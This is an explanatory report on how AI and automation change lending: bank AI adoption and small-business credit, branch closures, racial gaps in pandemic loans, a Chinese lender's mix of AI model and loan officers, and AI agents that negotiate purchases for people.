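The law may leave victims with much of the loss. *Statement for the Record* (Rust, 2026) explains that American law gives consumers rights against electronic transfers they did not authorise, but little protection if a scammer persuaded them to pay. An agent's payment could be hard to classify, because a customer might have authorised the agent to make purchases but not wanted that particular one.

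How scam losses are divided will also affect how carefully developers design their agents. A company that earns a fee on every payment and loses nothing to scams would have much the same incentives as a PPP lender. If it had to refund part of the loss, it would have a reason to make the agent ask who suggested the payment and hold the money if the answer didn't make sense.

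## Who gets credit when banks automate

Automation can also change which firms get loans. *How AI Adoption Might Affect Bank Lending* (Spiegel and colleagues, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco in September 2026, links greater use of AI at American banks to a falling share of small-business lending. Spiegel and colleagues suggest that AI mainly helps banks process hard information, such as credit scores and financial statements, which would make loans that depend on personal relationships less attractive by comparison.

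*Bank AI use was linked to a smaller share of small-business lending* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study in which researchers counted AI skills in banks' online job advertisements as an indirect measure of AI use. They matched the advertisements with regulatory data from 2021 to 2025 for 1,006 banks, which held more than 87% of the industry's assets. Small-business and farm loans made up 12% of lending at banks above the average on this measure and 21% at banks below it. The gap was nearly as wide among banks with less than $10 billion in assets (13.3% against 21.4%), so size alone does not explain it. Banks with more AI hiring also had returns on assets about 0.38 percentage points higher and slightly more problem loans.

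AI may not have caused this association. A bank with many large, complicated loans has more reason to hire AI specialists than one that lends mostly to farms, so the mix of loans may have come first. The measure is also crude because it relies on job ads. A small bank that bought AI software from a vendor could count as a non-user. Among small banks, 84% never advertised an AI job, so at most one in six could count as a heavy user, and those few were probably unusual in other ways.

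Small firms' share of a bank's lending can fall even if the bank lends them just as much as before. Suppose small firms owe a bank $100 million of its $500 million in total loans, or 20%. If AI makes large corporate loans easier to manage and the bank adds $300 million of them, the small-firm share drops to 12.5%.

*U.S. Banks' Artificial Intelligence and Small Business Lending*, a Census Bureau working paper, offers evidence that AI can help small firms. It uses a confidential survey with direct questions about technology, which found that the share of banks using AI rose from 14% in 2017 to 43% in 2019. Banks with heavier AI use lent significantly more to distant small firms, especially in poorer areas and places with fewer banks. Their distant borrowers defaulted less and paid lower interest rates, whereas the distant lending boom before the 2008 crisis ended in write-offs.

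The researchers used each bank's proximity to AI vendors to test whether AI caused the increase. The test works only if banks near vendors had no other reason to lend further away. They found no similar effect for cloud systems, other software or hardware, so general enthusiasm for technology is a less likely explanation.

Both findings could be right, because a bank can lend more to distant small firms while its corporate lending grows even faster. The AI in the Census survey also predates the language models that banks use now.

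### What banks use AI for

By October 2026, First Internet Bank of Indiana was using AI agents to review applications for SBA-backed business loans. The agents cut compliance reviews from 8–10 hours to less than one, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026).

A compliance review mostly applies written rules to documents, so automating it should lose little soft information. Automation may also help small borrowers, because a review can take as long for a small loan as for a large one. At $60 an hour for staff time, a nine-hour review costs $540, which is more than 1% of a $50,000 loan but only about 0.05% of a $1 million loan.

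Other tools come closer to the lending decision. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that AI now scores business borrowers and drafts loan memos, often at banks that have not updated their rules. The memo is one of the few places where an officer can record an impression of the borrower. A draft based on accounts and tax returns will leave that impression out unless the officer adds it, and a busy officer may not.

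American bank examiners have begun asking where banks use AI in areas such as lending and what human oversight they have, according to a report included in LLRX's news roundup *AI In Finance and Banking, June 15, 2026* (2026). *Fed's Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top regulator, believes that AI can expand access to credit and that banks should choose their own uses for it.

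### Lending after a branch closes

Branch closures provide stronger evidence about what small firms lose when a bank withdraws its local staff. Banks tend to close branches where business is already poor, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Nguyen (2019), in *Are Credit Markets Still Local?*, avoided this problem by studying mergers during the 2000s. Merged banks often close a branch in neighbourhoods where both banks had one, and Nguyen compared these neighbourhoods with others in the same county. Both banks had at least $10 billion in assets, as Chicago Policy Review's *In Small-Business Lending, Technology Hasn't Replaced Face-to-Face Contact* explains, so conditions in one neighbourhood are unlikely to have prompted the merger.

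After a closure, new small-business lending in the neighbourhood fell by $453,000 a year from a base of $4.7 million, or about 10%. It stayed lower for up to six years, for a total loss of about $2.7 million. The effect faded within six miles.

Nguyen's *Essays on Banking and Local Credit Markets*, her earlier doctoral thesis, notes that branch closures can have large effects even in areas with many branches, so lack of access to a bank does not seem to explain them. Firms could go to another bank, but its staff did not know them.

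Mortgages depend more on recorded facts than small-business loans do. In the article's online appendix, Nguyen shows that mortgage lending dipped after a branch closed and recovered when a new one opened. Small-business lending took much longer to recover. A new branch can serve mortgage applicants almost immediately, but its staff may need years to learn what the old branch's staff knew about local firms.

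Stricter lending standards at the acquiring bank do not explain the decline. They would also have reduced lending where only the acquired bank had a branch, but lending did not fall significantly there. Nguyen also ruled out higher borrowing costs and a switch to credit cards or home-equity loans.

However, lending did not fall after closures that followed eight mergers in 2008 and 2009, in which large banks took over failed or troubled ones. Nguyen suggests that close attention from regulators restrained these banks. If so, a bank can avoid at least some of the damage when it has a strong reason to keep lending.

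Automating a branch differs from closing it because the bank could keep its customers' records and the officers' notes, but it would still lose whatever the officers had not written down. In Nguyen's study, the decline was worst in marginalised neighbourhoods, so the firms there seem to have depended most on someone who knew them.

### Pandemic loans to Black-owned firms

Local officers do not always help the firms that most need them. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) studied 4.2 million first loans from the Paycheck Protection Program. They predicted each owner's race from their name and the firm's location and type of business. In a test group, 84% of the owners predicted to be Black had described themselves as Black.

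| Lender | Share of its loans that went to Black-owned firms | Share of all loans to Black-owned firms | Average loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fintech lenders | 26.5% | 53.6% | $31,228 |
| Four largest banks | 6.2% | 11.4% | $79,901 |
| Other large banks | 5.3% | 5.8% | $146,505 |
| Medium-sized banks | 4.1% | 11.5% | $142,616 |
| Small banks | 3.3% | 9.8% | $88,083 |

Fintech lenders automated the most and small banks the least. Part of the difference comes from costs. The average loan was about $24,300 for a Black-owned firm and $110,300 for a White-owned one. At a fee of 5%, those loans would earn the lender about $1,200 and $5,500. A bank that processed applications by hand and had more than it could handle had good reason to start with the larger loans. Online lenders could also reach areas with few bank branches.

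Black-owned firms were 39.7 percentage points more likely than other firms to get their loan from a fintech lender. The gap was still 12.1 points after Howell and colleagues adjusted for the loan's size and date and the firm's location, industry and legal form.

Fintech lenders differ from banks in many ways, so the researchers also followed 20 small and medium-sized banks that handed their application processing to software companies during the program. Compared with similar banks that did not automate, these banks increased the share of their loans going to Black-owned firms by 6 percentage points, from 4.4%. The increase was 4.3 points after adjusting for loan and firm characteristics. Customers still applied through the bank's own website, so a sudden change in who applied is less likely. But the sample is small, and the researchers grouped loans by postal area instead of by bank when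 calculating the margin of error, which may make the result look more precise than it is.

Lendio, an online loan marketplace, sent about 280,000 completed applications almost at random to either banks or fintech lenders. Fintech lenders treated Black-owned firms no differently from others, but at banks these firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely to get a loan. They were also 5.8 percentage points more likely to get no loan from any lender if Lendio had sent their application to a bank.

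Because the government guaranteed the loans, lenders had no financial reason to use race as a guide to repayment, so Howell and colleagues suspect prejudice. Consistent with this, they found that automation raised lending to Black-owned firms more in places with more racial hostility, which they measured with racist internet searches, tests of bias and housing segregation.

The researchers found no evidence that fraud explains the racial gap, although fintech lenders also made more suspicious loans. One of the researchers works at Ocrolus, a company that analyses financial documents for lenders, and another is an unpaid contractor there.

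The guarantee makes the program a good test of prejudice but limits what it can show about ordinary lending. A lender that cannot lose money gains nothing from an officer's insight into who will repay, so the program showed the harm that discretion can do without showing its main benefit. Passing over a Black applicant also cost a bank little, because it could lend to an equally profitable White applicant instead. Howell and colleagues expect competition to restrain prejudice more in normal times, but they also note that officers normally meet more applicants in person, which gives them more opportunity to act on prejudice.

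Research on mortgages has found less prejudice. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, reports that recorded risk factors explain most of the racial gap in refusals. The remaining gap is 1 to 2 percentage points, and risk factors the researchers could not observe explain at least part of it. Even software that ignored race approved minority applicants less often, because they tended to have lower credit scores and more debt. Automation can therefore remove an officer's prejudice and still leave a gap that comes from differences already in the records.

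### Knowledge and prejudice in the same decision

An officer can be both perceptive and prejudiced. In the earlier example, the officer approves 780 of 1,000 applicants with weak credit scores, and 60 of them default. Suppose a second group of 1,000 carries the same risk, but the officer dislikes its members and turns away half of those who make a good impression. He approves 390, of whom 30 default.

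The default rate is 7.7% in both groups, so the bank can't detect the prejudice from its loan losses. The prejudice also reduces the bank's earnings from the second group from 3,600 to 1,800. If the officer instead required a stronger impression from the second group, that group's borrowers would default less often than the first group's, and the bank could notice the difference.

Replacing the officer with the credit score ends the unequal treatment, but the bank then refuses all 2,000 applicants because it would lose money on them. The first group loses 780 loans and the second loses 390. The bank would do better to keep the officer's judgement and check for prejudice directly, for example by having another officer interview a random sample of the people he refused.

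The result is different for applicants with strong scores, only 2% of whom would default. Of every 1,000 applicants in each group, the officer would approve 888 in the first and 444 in the second. A bank that relied on the score would lend to all of them, so the second group would gain 556 loans and the first 112. Automation thus helps people whom officers treat unfairly if their scores are high enough to qualify them for a loan.

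### When rival lenders can measure more

Automation also affects borrowers by changing how lenders compete. *Information Span in Credit Market Competition* (He, Huang and Parlatore, 2024) models what happens to a bank's advantage in knowing its own borrowers when technology turns some of its soft information about them into hard information.

In their model, two banks compete to lend to one borrower. Both have software that passes or fails the borrower on hard information, and neither lends to a borrower who fails. One bank also deals with the borrower in person and uses what it learns to set the interest rate. The other bank faces a winner's curse, meaning it tends to win the borrowers its better-informed rival wanted least.

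He and colleagues distinguish two kinds of technical progress. Software can gain precision by measuring the same things more accurately, or span by measuring things that once required a visit. For instance, farm loan officers used to inspect crops and barns, but satellite images now let any lender assess some of those conditions remotely.

To see why span matters, suppose 100 farms have good accounts. Ten will default because of badly managed fields, another ten because of badly kept barns, and the other 80 will repay. A local bank visits every farm and knows which ones are sound, while an outside bank sees only the accounts. If the outside bank offers loans to all 100, it wins half of the sound farms and all of the bad ones, because the local bank refuses to lend to those. With 40 good loans and 20 defaults that cost 60 each, it must earn 30 on every good loan to break even. The farms will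 pay no more than 20, so the outside bank doesn't lend and the local bank can charge 20.

Satellite images then show both banks the condition of the fields. The outside bank can avoid ten of the bad farms, which leaves it with 40 good loans and ten bad ones. It now needs to earn only 15 per good loan, so it can enter the market and undercut the local bank.

More precise analysis of a farm's accounts would not reveal its fields or barns. In the model, greater precision often strengthens the bank that meets borrowers. When software makes mistakes, the outside bank can sometimes lend without competition to a good borrower whom the other bank's software has wrongly failed. As both programs become more accurate, they agree more often and this happens less.

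He and colleagues prove that a wider span always increases the total expected surplus from the projects that banks fund. But in an earlier version of the paper, they explain that borrowers' interest rates can rise or fall, depending on whether the weaker winner's curse or the better screening has the larger effect.

The model also takes the soft information as given. In practice, a local bank that earns less from farm loans might stop visiting farms, leaving nobody to inspect the barns. But He and colleagues cite other theorists who predict that once lenders share hard information, a bank has more reason to collect soft information that its rivals lack.

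### Which borrowers gain and which lose

Thin-file firms, which have little recorded history, have the most to lose if a bank removes its officers and puts nothing in their place. Nguyen's results suggest that a new lender does not quickly replace the old one. But the Census study suggests that better software can find good borrowers among firms with which a bank has no personal relationship. For any one firm, the outcome depends on whether the new data cover what the officer used to notice. A satellite can photograph the fields of a farmer who keeps poor accounts, but no data source would have recorded the second job that M. was only planning.

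Borrowers whom officers treated unfairly gain most when software handles the paperwork or evaluates them on a good record. They gain less if a bank trains its model on officers' past approvals, because the model can learn their prejudice. Meredith Piotti of the accounting firm Wolf and Company told the ABA Banking Journal (2025) that data bias, "both known and unknown", is among the biggest challenges in using AI for lending. Applicants from the disliked group who have weak scores may still do worse under automation, since a prejudiced officer approved some of them and a system that relies on the score approves none.

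The effect on borrowers locked in to one bank depends on who can see the new information. Satellite images are available to every lender, so they weaken a bank's hold on its customers. Software that analyses the payments in a firm's current account may strengthen that hold if only the firm's own bank has those records. The firm could then get a better offer elsewhere only if it could send its payment history to other lenders.

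A locked-in firm can also lose its loan. In the earlier pricing example, the firm with a weak score is overpaying, but if its bank dismisses the loan officer before any rival can measure what he knew about the firm, no lender will offer it a loan.

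## A Chinese lender that removed its loan officers and brought them back

A lender in Zhejiang, a province in eastern China, serves small-business owners who typically want several hundred thousand yuan. Loan officers assessed them from 2016 to 2020, and an AI model made every decision from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then hired new officers to make the final decision with the model's advice. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the company's records to examine when these officers' decisions were better than the model's advice and when they were worse.

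The company brought back its loan officers because the model was rejecting too many applicants, which was holding back growth. Chinese regulators had capped interest rates, so the company could no longer make up for a high risk of default by charging more. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in an updated version of the study, add that the company wanted to reach more clients for whom soft information may matter.

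The earlier worked example shows why a cap can make an officer's knowledge more valuable. To break even on applicants with a weak credit score, the bank in that example must earn 15 on each repaid loan if it relies on the score alone, but only 7.8 if an officer interviews them. If a regulator caps its earnings at 10 per repaid loan, the bank can lend to these applicants without losing money only if an officer interviews them.

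The study covers only loans approved in 2024, so it cannot show whether the company earned more after the officers returned than it did with the model alone.

### A 30-minute meeting

Customers apply through an app, a website or a branch, and a customer officer, whose job is to bring in business, helps them complete the form. The model then analyses more than 20,000 variables, including central bank credit records, data bought from other companies and the applicant's spending. It recommends approval or refusal and suggests a credit limit, an interest rate and a loan term, even for applicants it would refuse.

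A loan officer next meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about 30 minutes, asks about anything unclear, makes the decision and writes a comment justifying it. The loan officer therefore both hears the applicant's explanation and acts on it, as in Stein's example of an independent bank.

Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 approved loans.

| | Model's recommendation | Officer's decision |
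|---|---|---|
| Average credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Average interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Average term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

Officers were more generous on all three terms, and the model would have refused 61% of the loans they approved.

### Measuring what an officer adds

For each loan, Chen and colleagues calculated the lender's actual profit, which is the present value of the borrower's repayments minus the sum lent. They then estimated the profit the lender would have made on the model's terms. They measured what the officer added as the difference between the two profits, as a percentage of the sum lent.

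In the paper's worked example, the model recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan in January 2024 and repaid it by December, which earned the lender 5,933 yuan. The model's limit was half the officer's, so the researchers assume the borrower would have drawn half as much under it, 50,000 yuan. That loan would have earned 3,491 yuan at the model's higher rate. By this calculation, the officer added 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the sum borrowed.

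The mean across all loans was −0.495%, a loss of 495 yuan for every 100,000 borrowed. But the median was 0.020%, and officers added value on 52% of loans. A minority of bad results pulled the mean down. Even after the researchers capped the most extreme 1% at each end, the results ranged from −27.4% to 11.2%.

By this measure, officers gain mainly by lending more to people who repay. Suppose an officer doubles the model's limit and keeps its interest rate. The officer is then responsible for half the result, which is a 4% gain if the loan earns 8%, or a 20% loss if the borrower defaults and the lender loses 40%. The gain can't exceed the interest, but a default can wipe out much of the principal, which probably explains the long tail of losses. In Chen and colleagues' regression on the loan terms, differences in the credit limit accounted for 89% of the explained variation.

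### What the officers wrote down

The comments let the researchers see some of the soft information that officers used. The researchers recorded whether a comment was among the longest quarter, and whether it discussed the firm's suppliers and customers, offers of help from the borrower's family, or the reasons for a lawsuit. For example, one officer explained that a client had a pending legal case, "but he is the plaintiff." The researchers also counted referrals from existing clients or acquaintances.

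That comment corrects a misleading record, but it is not very soft information. A court file would show who was suing whom, and the lender could give the model that fact if the lender had access to the file. A son's promise to help pay the interest is softer, because its value depends on the son and on how the officer judged his sincerity. The lender could make the promise harder information by having him sign the loan agreement. So some of what officers added was probably hard information that the model did not yet have.

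The table compares loans with and without each feature, after adjusting for the month, the industry and the officer. The effects are in percentage points of the amount borrowed, so 0.86 means 860 yuan on a loan of 100,000.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Effect on what the officer added |
|---|---|---|
| **Soft information** | | |
| Family support | 7.7% | +0.86 |
| Explanation of a lawsuit | 8.3% | +0.60 |
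| Long comment | 26.9% | +0.52 |
| Suppliers and customers | 2.4% | +0.51 |
| Referral | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| **Conflicts of interest** | | |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | 5.0% | −1.05 |
| Interest rate no higher than the customer officer suggested | 17.3% | −0.93 |
| Officer behind colleagues in approvals that day | 55.1% | −0.70 |
| Last working hour on Friday | 2.9% | −0.63 |
| **Complexity and fatigue** | | |
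| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38.3% | −1.39 |
| Officer has little experience of the industry | 21.6% | −0.68 |
| Half-hour before dinner | 8.0% | −0.37 |
| Busiest hours | 25.6% | −0.24 |

### Favours, targets and fatigue

Two of the conflicts involve personal ties. In China, people from the same place often form networks, and an officer may be lenient with a borrower from his or her own hometown. Chen and colleagues also suspect a favour when a loan officer accepts the low interest rate that a customer officer proposed to win the business. The second measure is weak evidence, because a lower rate directly reduces the lender's profit whatever the officer's motive. In their update, they look instead at customer officers in remote areas, whose work is harder to check, and find an effect of −0.60.

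The company itself created another conflict. Officers earned larger bonuses for approving more loans, and a big screen in their meeting room showed everyone's progress in real time. Officers who had fallen behind added less to the loans they approved.

Chen and colleagues put all thirteen features into one regression, which explained only about 3% of the variation in officers' results. Soft information accounted for 9% of that explained variation, conflicts of interest for 18%, and complexity and fatigue for 33%. Most of the difference between good and bad decisions therefore remains unexplained.

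Nearly all of the 33% came from borrowers who had loans elsewhere. The two time-of-day measures were no longer statistically significant, so the evidence that tired officers did worse is weak. It is also unclear why the other loans mattered. The 2025 paper treats them as a sign of complexity, while the update treats them as a sign that officers trusted the model too little, since the model has more data on such borrowers. The update illustrates this attitude with the remark "we have better judgement than the model". A simpler possibility is that people with other debts default more often, so a larger limit loses more money regardless of how clearly the officer was thinking.

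Officers' knowledge and their favours both had larger effects when they approved someone the model would have refused. On these loans, explaining a lawsuit was associated with a gain of 1.07 points, compared with an insignificant 0.16 on loans the model would also have approved. A shared home province was associated with a loss of 1.62 points on these loans, compared with an insignificant 0.49 on the others. A rule that lets officers override refusals therefore gives them more room to use what they know and to help their friends.

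Officers can also misread soft information when they have nothing to gain from doing so. At M.'s credit union, Campbell and colleagues found that using soft information led to worse loans on busy days, before weekends and around national holidays. It also led to worse loans when the officer had previously worked in sales, and when the officer and the borrower were both men. They attribute these results to limited attention, habits from earlier work and shared identity, not dishonesty.

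Chen and colleagues attribute poor decisions on Friday afternoons to weekly targets, while Campbell and colleagues attribute them to distraction. The difference matters to a lender trying to fix the problem, because changing the bonus will not help an officer who is distracted by the coming weekend.

### New evaluations in July 2024

On 1 July 2024, the Zhejiang lender began giving equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on that officer's approvals over the previous 12 months. Until then, it had not explicitly counted loan quality. Several of the effects changed after the new weighting began.

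| Feature of the loan | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|
| Family support | +0.41 | +1.34 |
| Explanation of a lawsuit | +0.42 | +0.84 |
| Same home province | −1.58 | −0.40 |
| Officer behind colleagues | −0.55 | −1.01 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | −1.01 | −2.03 |
| Busiest hours | about 0 | −0.65 |

Officers seem to have used soft information better and done fewer favours once bad loans counted against them. Qian and colleagues had similarly found that ratings at a Chinese bank improved after a reform made individual officers more accountable. But at the lender, pressure to keep up with colleagues did more harm than before, perhaps because half of the officers' evaluation still depended on how many loans they approved. Complexity and fatigue also mattered more, and Chen and colleagues suggest this is because careful decisions demand more concentration.

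The new policy applied to every officer at once, so no officers stayed under the old one for comparison. Officers also had six more months of experience with the model by the second half of the year. The study leaves out loans that had not yet come due, which were probably more common among later approvals. The comparison shows that particular effects changed, but not that officers added more on average.

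### How much depends on the estimate of the model's profit

The model would have rejected most of these borrowers, yet the calculation counts the profit from lending to them as the model's. Some of the rates it suggested were so high that the borrowers might not have accepted them. As a check, Chen and colleagues replaced those rates with the average rate on the previous month's loans, reasoning that the company would have lent the money to someone else. The effects of soft information, conflicts of interest, complexity and fatigue changed little, but the effect of comments on suppliers and customers was no longer clearly significant.

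In the update, Chen and colleagues use a similar substitution as their main method, and the mean rises from −0.495% to +0.209%. The median becomes 0.177%, and officers add value on 57% of loans. Whether officers helped on average therefore depends on a hypothetical interest rate.

Even with the new rate, the estimate uses the refused borrower's own repayments. If the company had lent the money to another firm instead, that firm's repayments would be the relevant ones. If it had lent the money to no one, it would have made no lending profit. The second case matters because the company brought officers back when it was making too few loans. The mean and standard deviation of profits in the 2025 paper imply that the loans the model would have refused earned at least 6,500 yuan each on average. If the money would otherwise have sat idle, the officers' decisions were clearly more profitable than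 the model's.

The profit figures also leave out the officers' pay. Each officer approved an average of 792 loans in 2024, so an officer paid 200,000 yuan a year, for example, would add about 250 yuan to the cost of each loan. In the 2025 paper, the officers' average profit was already 223 yuan lower than the model's, and this cost would more than double the gap. In the update, it would use up about a quarter of the officers' 1,044-yuan advantage.

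Another weakness is that the calculation for the worked loan halves the amount, even though the model's limit would have allowed the 100,000 yuan the borrower drew. At the model's rate, a 100,000 yuan loan would have earned the lender about 6,982 yuan, and the officer's gain of 2.44% would become a loss of about 1.05%.

In their update, Chen and colleagues test this by assuming that borrowers would have drawn the same amount unless the model's limit prevented it. Most of the benefits of soft information then lose statistical significance. The benefit of family support, for instance, falls to 0.13 points, which is within the margin of error of zero. The losses from conflicts of interest remain significant, including 0.89 points when the officer and borrower come from the same province. The study's evidence that discretion causes losses is therefore stronger than its evidence that soft information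 has benefits.

The calculation also assumes that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's loan would have defaulted on the model's. Liu (2026), in a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, considers this the most troubling assumption. A larger or longer loan can push a borrower into default, and the estimate then counts the model's smaller loan as a default too, which hides part of the harm from the larger loan. The error could also run the other way. At another Chinese lender, which Liu (2020) studied in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, larger loans seem to have increased the share that borrowers repaid, perhaps because the extra money helped their businesses.

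Finally, the data contain only loans that officers approved. Liu argues that this probably makes soft information look more useful than it is. An officer who hears that a son will help pay has a reason to approve the loan, while one who hears something worrying may refuse, and that case never enters the data. The sample also omits good borrowers whom officers turned away, so it can't measure the harm from those rejections. *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that when loan officers at a major Chinese bank were short of attention, they were more likely to reject applicants of low social status without careful review.

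Liu suggests looking only at loans that both the officer and the model approved, where the officer changed just the terms. In the 2025 paper's results for these 7,227 loans, family support still had a significant effect of 0.61 points, long comments had a less certain effect of 0.47, and the other three kinds of soft information had no effect distinguishable from zero. Liu also recommends publishing how often officers refused applicants whom the model would have approved. If the share is below 5%, the missing loans are a small concern, but 20–30% would call for much more caution.

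### What a machine can find in the same file

Liu's own study allows a cleaner comparison, because the lender assigned borrowers to officers at random. The lender made unsecured loans averaging 55,000 yuan, about $8,000, to small businesses between 2011 and 2015. Every borrower paid roughly the same interest rate, so officers mainly chose whether to lend and how much. They had 70 recorded facts about each borrower and photographs of the business, and they could telephone the borrower, relatives or colleagues.

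Liu trained a model to predict repayment from the recorded facts and tested it on 6,776 loans not used in training. The model reassigned each month's loan sizes among the borrowers approved that month, giving the larger loans to those with the highest predicted chance of repayment, up to the amount they had requested. Liu then trained another model to imitate each officer's use of the recorded facts and treated the remaining differences in loan size as the officer's soft information.

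| How the lender sets loan sizes | Profit rate |
|---|---|
| Simple linear model | 13.5% |
| Officers, recorded facts only | 14.0% |
| Officers, recorded facts and soft information | 15.6% |
| Machine-learning model, recorded facts only | 21.5% |

Soft information raised the officers' profit rate by 1.6 percentage points, which Liu considers a lower estimate. But the machine-learning model earned 7.5 points more than the officers did from the same recorded facts. The officers' main weakness was in how they used those facts. Liu split the facts into simple categories and found that 147 of them helped predict repayment, but each officer used only 25 to 56. The officers also missed combinations of facts, such as a level of education that mattered in one industry but not in another. The simple linear model missed these too, and it did slightly worse than the officers.

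The officers overreacted to a single very bad figure in a borrower's accounts, and the more experienced ones overreacted more. But such a figure also prompted them to investigate. They spent an average of 77 minutes on these applications, compared with 68 on others, and the soft information they gathered predicted profits slightly better. If a lender hid alarming figures to prevent overreaction, its officers might no longer know when to investigate further.

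The machine-learning model still depended on people. Some of the recorded facts came from employees who had visited each business to collect its accounts. Officers had also already refused many applicants, so the result does not show that the lender could do without them. Without their screening, the model might fail as default models did when mortgage lenders stopped screening. In a further test, Liu trained the algorithm on loans from the officers who were best at gathering soft information, and it did better than either the officers or the machine alone.

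### Replacing people or letting them adjust a score

The car-loan experiment that Khoei cites, reported in *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020), randomly assigned 140,000 applications to full automation or human underwriting. Machine-underwritten loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. They also carried higher interest rates.

According to the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complicated, people did much worse, while the machine's results stayed fairly stable. This is the opposite of what we would expect if human insight helped most in difficult cases. The gap was also wider near underwriting cutoffs where employees' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. Chen and colleagues explain that underwriters had an incentive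 to underprice loans to win business.

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran a randomised experiment in which discretion helped. The lenders granted trade credit, which lets a customer pay for goods later, and relied on an outside company's credit-scoring model. Half of them received a slider on the scoring platform that let them adjust the model's result. When lenders used it to depart from the recommended credit line, late payments fell further and customers placed larger orders, as Sutherland (2021) explains in *Technology is changing lending*. Credit risk fell most for private companies without social media accounts, presumably because the model had less information about them.

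In their experiments, Jansen and colleagues replaced the human underwriter with a machine, while Costello and colleagues kept the model and let people correct it. A lender can therefore do better with a machine than with people and still gain from letting people adjust the machine's score. Trade credit may also suit human judgement unusually well. It is short-term and tied to a sale, so the seller may notice quickly when a customer's orders change. A loan officer who talks to a borrower for half an hour has much less information.

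### Designing the override

How a lender presents the model's advice can affect how people use it. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University. Loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question the model's advice instead of accepting it automatically. Another lender first showed its officers a credit score as advice, then made the algorithm's decision the default and let officers override it. Yanting Chen and colleagues found that the score alone did not noticeably reduce officers' bias against borrowers from elsewhere, but making the algorithm's decision the default did. Under the default, officers made only modest changes to the algorithm's decisions.

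In Zhejiang, officers face no such default and often depart from the advice. A lender could still let officers override a refusal but require them to give a specific reason that someone can check later, such as a named relative who has agreed to help pay. It could also send applications from an officer's home province to a different officer. Under either rule, officers could still use most of what they learned in the meeting.

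How often officers agree with a model is a poor guide to how well such an arrangement works. China Daily (2026) reports that agreement between AI and human credit decisions at MYbank, a Chinese online lender, rose from 39% to 90%. Agreement may have risen because the model learned to make the decisions good officers make, or because the officers stopped objecting. In the second case, the bank would still be paying people to review loans but would get little soft information from them.

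A randomised trial can separate these possibilities. Su (2025) registered a trial, *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, in which a bank planned to give a random group of loan officers an AI assistant trained on its past loans, from September 2025 to September 2026. That design can show whether the assistant helps officers. To learn whether officers help the model, the Zhejiang lender would need to follow the model's decision for a random sample of applicants and send the others to officers as usual. It would lose some profitable loans that officers would have approved and the model refused, but it would find out what happens to applicants whom the model approves and officers now turn away.

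## AI agents that bargain for people

The Zhejiang loan officers used their half-hour meetings to learn about borrowers. An AI agent that buys or sells for someone mainly needs to learn about the person it represents. Even if it knows exactly what that person wants, it can still bargain badly. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use such agents for deals with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan (2026).

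Suppose a woman asks an agent to buy her a used bicycle. The agent pays $65 for one that a better negotiator would have bought for $55, so weak bargaining costs her $10. If the frame is too small for her, she has wasted the whole $65, and better bargaining would have saved her only $10 of it.

Experiments can separate losses caused by weak bargaining from losses caused by missing information. If two agents have the same instructions and one gets better prices, the difference comes from bargaining. If an agent does better only after it learns something new about the person it represents, the earlier loss came from missing that information.

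### Six hundred people and one used car

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) asked people to write instructions for AI agents that would negotiate the price of a 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. A deal between those prices would divide a $4,000 gain between the two sides, and neither would gain anything without a deal.

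Each participant wrote one set of instructions for a buyer's agent and another for a seller's. They saw good and bad examples and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked. Each participant's bonus depended on the average gain of their two agents, and a $2,000 average earned them $2. In a comparison group, pairs of people bargained over the same car themselves in real time.

eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by a company that sells simulations of buyers, gives the samples as 299 people who instructed agents and 304 who bargained for themselves. All the agents used the same model, and each buyer's agent faced many sellers' agents.

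The agents' results varied slightly more than those of people bargaining for themselves, even though the agents all had the same goal, facts and model. The variance was 16.5% higher, according to eLLMo, which makes the standard deviation only about 8% higher.

People split the $4,000 equally in about 35% of their deals, compared with 14% for agents. In *Alex Imas*, a podcast interview, Imas explains that such norms keep human results close together and that agents did not follow them by default. Some agents offered an equal split because their instructions told them to. A person follows this norm without being told, but may not think to include it in an agent's instructions. Losing the norm did not lower participants' average earnings, since the money one side missed went to the other.

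Each agent faced many opponents, so the researchers could check whether the same people's agents kept doing well. In *Agentic Interactions*, a summary of a talk by Imas, Bronevetsky (2026) reports that 73% of the variation in results depended on who had written the instructions. The writers' measured traits, such as demographics and negotiating experience, explained 17%, and differences in the text of the instructions explained 63%. These two shares must overlap, because they add up to more than 73%.

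According to eLLMo, gender predicted results even though the agents had no information about the gender of the people who wrote their instructions. Women who sold the car themselves did worse than men, but agents selling on women's instructions did better than those selling on men's.

### Machine fluency and specification hazard

Imas and colleagues use "machine fluency" to mean the ability to get an AI agent to pursue one's own goal. The reversed gender gap suggests that this differs from skill at bargaining in person. In the talk that Bronevetsky summarises, bad instructions set strict limits, such as a maximum price, while good ones described a strategy and an overall goal.

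For example, a buyer might tell an agent never to pay more than $19,500, hoping to make it bargain hard. If the seller's agent won't go below $20,000, the talks fail and the buyer pays a dealer $22,000. By following its instructions exactly, the agent has cost the buyer $2,000.

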